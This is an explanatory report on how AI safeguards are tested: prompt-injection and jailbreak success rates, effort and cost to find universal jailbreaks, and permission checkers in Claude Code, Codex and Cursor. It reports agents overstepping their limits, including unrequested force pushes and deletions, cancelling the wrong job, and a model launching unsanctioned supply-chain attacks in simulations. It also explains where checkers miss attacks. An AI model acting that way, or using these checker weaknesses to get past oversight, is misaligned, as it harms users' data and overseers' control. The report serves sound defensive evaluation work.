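The attack success rates from 2025 no longer describe the leading models. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, was an intermediate stage. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Rates for rival models were as high as 92%.

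Resistance also varied with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the fixed set from the 2025 challenge because its models scored at or near the maximum, so the set no longer distinguished between them. It switched to a set of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan had collected in 28 new scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which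 may have included such safeguards.

This set will probably become a weaker test over time too. After the earlier competition on hidden instructions, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but it also makes later attacks of the same type less surprising. Anthropic warns, citing Nasr's team, that models can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Its report on Opus 5, published in July 2026, therefore includes tests with attackers who revise their attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models had their reasoning mode on.

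| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Using a computer's screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

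Opus 5 was much harder to attack than its predecessor in all three tests. About one coding attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5 alone, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The per-scenario figure matters more if a real attacker could try 200 times without anyone noticing.

The coding test was also not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan's attack program had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. A model's size was still a poor guide to its resistance. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a smaller line of models than Opus, and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5.

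Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones in jailbreak tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that a program revised step by step. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covers two of the models and reports that the strongest of these adaptive attacks succeeded on 11.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8.

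### The Trajectory Labs test

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare it with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

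| Agent | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with a permission checker | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass permissions, without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero result is weak evidence of how much auto mode's checker adds, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without the checker. Even zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a small underlying success rate. The test is more informative about Codex, where switching from Full Access to Auto-review cut successes from about 137 to 42.

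Anthropic's browsing results are better evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks often got past the model without it. Auto mode cut the attacks' success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% on Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero on Mythos 5. But auto mode combines the permission checker with a filter that scans incoming content, and Anthropic gives no separate figures for the two in that test, so either could account for most of the reduction.

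Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic prevented it from tuning its models to them, which is an advantage over a public set. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to defeat auto mode or Auto-review, so they were not adaptive for the systems under test. The experience of Nasr's team suggests that such a revision could raise the rates considerably. Using Opus 4.7 might also have affected the comparison between companies. Related models often share weaknesses, which would make the test harder for Claude, but Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to correct the faults of its own older model.

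Other details limit the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. It also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

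Simon Willison, a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, responded in August 2026 that he would "like to see more independent confirmation". He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another, but could not see how any version of it would stop certain attacks through malicious third-party software. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported a working attack on Claude Code; Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from the news site The Register and had not publicly addressed the finding, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

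Testers can measure what a safeguard adds directly by running the same attacks with it on and off, using a model that doesn't stop most of them by itself. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine security settings across six coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences between models could not affect the results. The 23 coding tasks contained malicious material but could still be completed safely, and the team measured both completed tasks and successful attacks.

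Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only setting reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8% and lowered completion by 34 points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced attack success and slightly improved completion. Letting agents skip some or all confirmations helped them finish more work but raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. That setting means different things in different harnesses, so the figure does not measure Claude Code's auto mode. The attacks were also fixed, and Zhu and colleagues found cases in which an agent could still reach a forbidden operation through a tool or command that the settings allowed. An adaptive attacker would look for those routes, so the low success rates under restrictive settings may not hold against one.

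## Tests of the effort and money needed to break misuse safeguards

An attacker who keeps trying will usually get past a safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI models with the companies' cooperation, and by December 2025 it had found a jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones if every model fails, so testers have begun to measure how much time or money a jailbreak takes.

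Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard helps with decisions because attackers have limited resources. A safeguard that takes a specialist a week to break will stop most people, though perhaps not a government, while one that takes ten minutes will stop hardly anyone. A developer can set a minimum level of effort that a model's safeguards must require before release, and can check whether a new filter increases the effort needed. AISI also argues that delay is useful because it creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but criminals cannot yet use it cheaply.

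Most tests of effort are searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. Planning a serious attack means getting answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. AISI looks for jailbreaks that extract forbidden answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards, so a jailbreak could meet only one of the two standards.

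### Expert hours

In its best-known comparison, AISI tested two models released six months apart with requests about biological misuse, a topic that companies guard more heavily than most. Its expert bypassed the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Bypassing the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI credits the improvement to additional safeguards and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks, not to more capable models.

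The effort needed to break a single model's safeguards also varies by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. A developer that published only the five-hour figure would overstate how hard the model is to break on those other topics. Davies also found that the latest models from different companies could take from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are among the easiest to break because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

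The latest figure is from May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time does not mean that safeguards had weakened. It may mean that developers now guard against hacking nearly as heavily as biological misuse, but a single figure is weak evidence.

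Davies calls time a rough metric. Each figure comes from one team attacking one model, and a lucky early guess could shorten the search considerably. Davies also says the red team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so if a model still takes six hours to break after a year, its safeguards have probably become stronger.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combined them at random to produce 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer designed another 500 without tailoring them to a particular model.

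The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 and had to succeed on 75%.

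| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, but the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

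The average cost is the amount the team spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply spending of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for someone who works through the attacks one at a time and stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one proves universal

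A further correction accounts for attacks that are near-copies of each other. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tries it on 95 more, for a total of 103. A standard calculation gives 103 as the sample needed to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one. If one attack in ten passes the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack instead of 103.

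The estimated cost depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, it is $24 by the simple average, $206 for an attacker who screens attacks first, and $954 for one who tests every attack in full. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, but the screening method makes it the most expensive of the four in which the team found universal jailbreaks. The order of the models is much more stable. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break when the team varied their assumptions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

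The $14,000 figure needs care because nobody found a jailbreak at that price. When none of *n* attacks succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Timm's team converts this limit into a minimum cost of about $14,200. The minimum is the same for both stronger models in every domain, so it can't be used to tell which of those two is safer. It is also the same for the two weaker models in biology. It applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way.

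An expert would spend much less on the weaker models. About 77% of the expert-designed attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. At those rates, an expert would need to try one or two attacks on average to find a universal one, while a random search would need to try about 16.

The automated judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. In a human-labelled sample, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, it missed 33%, based on 60 cases. If the judge missed a third of successes for every attack, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors cannot be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the judge's miss rate still weakens the evidence from finding none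 in biology for Grok 4.5.

The leaderboard also does not measure false blocks, where a model refuses a harmless request. All its requests are harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect chemistry score. The team tested models through a chat interface without tools, so the results do not cover harnesses, sandboxes or approval steps.

Developers have released several stronger models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them, including Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts to get help from that model succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% of the time for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the success rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%. These rates are for single attempts, so they do not measure how much effort or money a universal jailbreak would take.

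### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under the standard, no known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques should reliably produce usable help in the five domains. The standard requires little that is new, because several developers already use defences that meet it and have described them publicly.

A model that fails the standard has a weakness that its developer could have fixed with known methods. Timm and colleagues state that passing does not guarantee security, a limit that Nasr's team sees in every such test. A passing model has resisted one collection of attacks in five domains. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended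 models.

Like a fixed set of attacks, the standard could also lose value as developers train models against it. A model trained to resist all 67 techniques could still be vulnerable to a new one, even though the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, too many for a developer to block one by one. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would help them reject weak products, but they would need other evidence before trusting a model that passed.

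### AISI's example safety case

Measuring the hours or dollars needed to break safeguards does not determine how much effort is enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers a five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence. To make the final decision, developers still need a way to connect test results with harm.

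*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The example concerns an imaginary developer and argues that its model, with safeguards, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the argument, which has five main steps:

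1. A red team attacks each safeguard and records how much effort it takes to get past it. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical.
2. The developer combines the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.
3. It enters that delay into an "uplift model", which estimates how many attempts at harm would succeed. The model also needs tests of what the AI can do and estimates of who might misuse it.
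4. After release, the developer keeps measuring the risk, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks.
5. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes who can use the model.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps fit together. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a type of attack. Without AI, 2% succeed, but 10% would succeed with an unguarded model, which would raise the number of successful attacks from two a year to ten. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes an attacker 40 hours, and the developer estimates that 90 of the 100 would attempt the attack without the model rather than spend that long. On average, the ten who persist with the model carry out one successful attack, and the other 90 carry out 1.8. The total is 2.8, so the safeguarded model adds 0.8 attacks a year and passes if the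 developer's threshold is one added attack a year.

If only 80 give up, the 20 who persist carry out two successful attacks and the 80 who give up carry out 1.6, so the model adds 1.6 attacks a year and fails. The red team's result is still 40 hours. The outcome changed because of an assumption about how attackers respond to delay, which is much harder to test than the safeguards. People who want to cause serious harm may also be unusually persistent.

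The argument also depends on real attackers needing about as much effort as the red team. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, so an estimate based on experts would be cautious for novices. But a criminal group with better tools might be faster than the experts.

Combining the separate results can also overstate the effort needed. Adding the delay from the model's refusals to the delay from an external filter counts the same work twice if one trick defeats both. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap.

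The developer must also notice new jailbreaks and respond quickly. In the invented example, if someone published an attack that made the model easier to misuse, so that 50 people persisted, the model would add four successful attacks a year. A repair within one month would limit the extra harm to about a third of an attack, while a six-month delay would allow two. *An Example Safety Case* uses a reaction time of one month but calls this an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's own cautious estimate. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks may not reveal attacks that criminals keep secret.

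Competing models complicate the choice of baseline. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If a developer counts the help already available from a weaker competitor, its own model will appear to add less risk, even though the public is no safer. Developers should therefore state in a safety case which other tools they assume attackers already have. They could use a similar safety case to justify how much an agent may do alone.

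### Limits of effort as a measure

The effort measured in a test depends on the tester's tools and access as well as on the safeguard. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by British and American government testers in 2025, that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced another automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. Experts produce more attacks per hour with such tools.

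Testers' access can also change. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government testers had previously received non-public versions of Anthropic's systems and data on its filters. A team without that information might take longer to break the same safeguards, which would make the model look safer than before. Dollar estimates also depend on the price per attempt, so a company that halved its prices would halve the estimated cost of a jailbreak without changing its safeguards.

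The effort needed to break a safeguard can drop sharply and quickly once someone publishes a method. AISI's 10-minute result used an attack that was already public, whereas the seven-hour result included the time spent inventing one. If someone had published that new attack beforehand, the seven-hour test might also have taken minutes. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A developer that hosts its own model can often block a published attack, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

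A jailbreak that takes little effort or money may also be nearly harmless. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the method added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. It still added a filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though ordinary coding requests are now blocked more often too.

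There was no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Even the word "jailbreak" was in dispute. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have broken the model soon after its launch, which Anthropic rejected. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to use it, and how easily someone could obtain it. Only the last two concern effort, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 even if it is easy to use and obtain.

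The baseline changes as other tools improve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a software flaw called Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner can detect it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system in November, which also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

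None of these measures covers overreach, in which a model takes unauthorised actions that nobody asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It attacked simulated targets without authorisation, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt, so the results do not show how often such actions would get through in normal use. But a model that is difficult and expensive to jailbreak could still behave this way.

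## Approval by people and by permission checkers

Coding agents originally asked the user to approve risky actions. But people tire of constant prompts and stop reading them, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, now offer permission checkers that answer most of the prompts for the user.

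### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Each action that the agent proposes in auto mode goes through the same steps, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The harness looks for a matching rule. Users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and a match normally settles the matter. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
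2. With a few exceptions, the harness allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic leaves these edits unchecked because users can review them later in the project's change history.
3. Everything else goes to the permission checker, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
4. The checker's first stage answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
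5. If the checker blocks the action, the harness tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user instead.

The last step, asking the user, is impossible when another program runs Claude Code with nobody watching. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action.

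The checker reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent about to delete something may produce a convincing reason why the deletion is safe. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the checker worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

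In one logged incident, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest-looking name on a shared computing cluster. With tool results removed, the checker can't determine whether the agent found a job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks for such work and passes the result to the checker.

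Most of the checker's instructions concern consent. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because a force push overwrites the history of a branch and the user has not said which branch. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but that limit can disappear in a long session when the harness condenses earlier messages to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

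An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. The checker therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with the user's request.

### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands. A reviewing model checks an action only when the agent requests permission to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in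 three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, which is in line with OpenAI's estimate of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's checker. According to *Auto-review*, it typically receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information could help the reviewer trace where a job's name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to an agent's excuses and to planted text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

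In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach cases. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections rises to 9.8% when those that delete or tamper with data are included, although the team considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

Cursor's version has the same name and applies its checks in a similar order. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, actions on an approved list run immediately, actions that can run in a sandbox run there, and a small model reviews the rest. This model can open project files before deciding, since a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. If the agent still tries to proceed after a block, Cursor asks the user for approval.

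Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the Auto-review model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. They tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from Cursor's own staff and on invented dangerous cases. They also repeated cases to find any that the reviewer allowed on some runs and blocked on others, usually because its instructions were unclear. They don't report what share of dangerous actions the reviewer allowed, so the low interruption rate could reflect good judgement or leniency. Cursor's documentation warns that Auto-review "is not a security boundary".

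| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the checker reviews | Most commands and network access | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that are neither pre-approved nor able to run in the sandbox |
| When control returns to the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, or when the agent chooses to ask | When the agent insists on a blocked action |
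| Published block rate | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | None |

The block rates do not show which checker is strictest. Codex's reviewer blocks about 1% of the actions it reviews but only 0.07% of everything the agent does, because the sandbox handles most of the routine work without review. The miss rates are not directly comparable either, because they come from different test cases, and real overreach may be harder to detect than synthetic overreach.

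### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic published its first measurements of auto mode in March 2026, when the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the default is now Sonnet 5). The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and the 17% miss rate from the 52 real cases of overreach. The checker also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

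Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three to everyday use. It is also the least precise, because each of the 52 cases shifts it by almost two percentage points. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. A checker might also be more likely to miss those cases.

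In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly detected that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent tries a force push, which can overwrite shared history. The user never mentioned a force push, but the checker treats the request as permission because it is close enough to the action. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker treated that single approval as a general one.

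This also suggests why the checker did better on data leaks. Sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong under almost any request, so the checker seldom has to work out what the user meant. Anthropic tried to fix the consent problem by rewording the checker's instructions, but every version lost more than it gained. AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, tests this weakness directly.

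Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all approval prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Its next study measured how carefully people review actions.

### People and the checker on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and published the results in August 2026. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

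The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the checker had allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

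If either a person or the checker could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person would therefore have raised the checker's catch rate by about half a percentage point. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of the ones it missed, so the commands that got past the checker were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

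This calculation assumes that people who work alongside a checker would be as inattentive as the testers. They might do better if they saw only a few difficult prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it could also arise because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts and so make more of the later decisions.

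The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully. But the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. The study cannot show which effect was larger.

The commands were also plainly dangerous, which probably made them easier for both the testers and the checker to catch. This makes the testers' result look worse, because missing an obvious danger suggests that most of them were not reading at all. But the study leaves out vague requests, where a person has a real advantage over a checker. Only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" was supposed to include the shared ones. The study is good evidence that a checker beats an inattentive person on obvious cases, but much weaker evidence about vague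 ones.

Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for the testers or the checker in the study. The 0.4% rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode did well just by blocking everything, but Anthropic changed the checker between March and the study.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These sessions involved real projects, which addresses one objection to the tester study. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the overall rate of serious harm in either mode.

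### Finding and fixing misses with Apollo Research

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the checker and recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes, and by adding rules about which data could go where.

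Apollo then retested the checker on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out test matters most. If the old checker had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would have missed about 8%: half of the 12% the old one missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught. That is close to the overall figure, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic does not report how the false-block rate changed, so the new checker may have missed fewer attacks simply because it was stricter. The 7% figure also does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the checker's weak points.

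Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies some design questions that the fixes did not settle. One is when a checker should step in, since an agent may write a harmful script long before running it. Blocking scripts as they are written stops some work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until they run leaves fewer chances to catch the harmful ones. Another is how to get a user's informed consent during a task that lasts for days.

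Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it published the August results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It had an interest in a good result. Outside researchers have since studied approval with different methods, and their findings are less favourable to auto mode.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid both constant prompts and a model's guesses by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

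One group approved actions one at a time. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
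| Model reviews, then asks the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User writes rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any necessary action, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

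The model's results are more relevant to auto mode. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but participants approved 46% of them. A checker that detects every problem can still give poor protection if it leaves the decision to a user who approves the action. When auto mode blocks an action, it first returns the block to the agent and involves the user only after repeated blocks, which avoids some of these approvals.

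Yan's participants blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, even though their cases were less clear-cut. They saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third of those were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People may review actions reasonably well when problems are common and plainly described, but in real coding sessions problems are rare and the prompts are technical.

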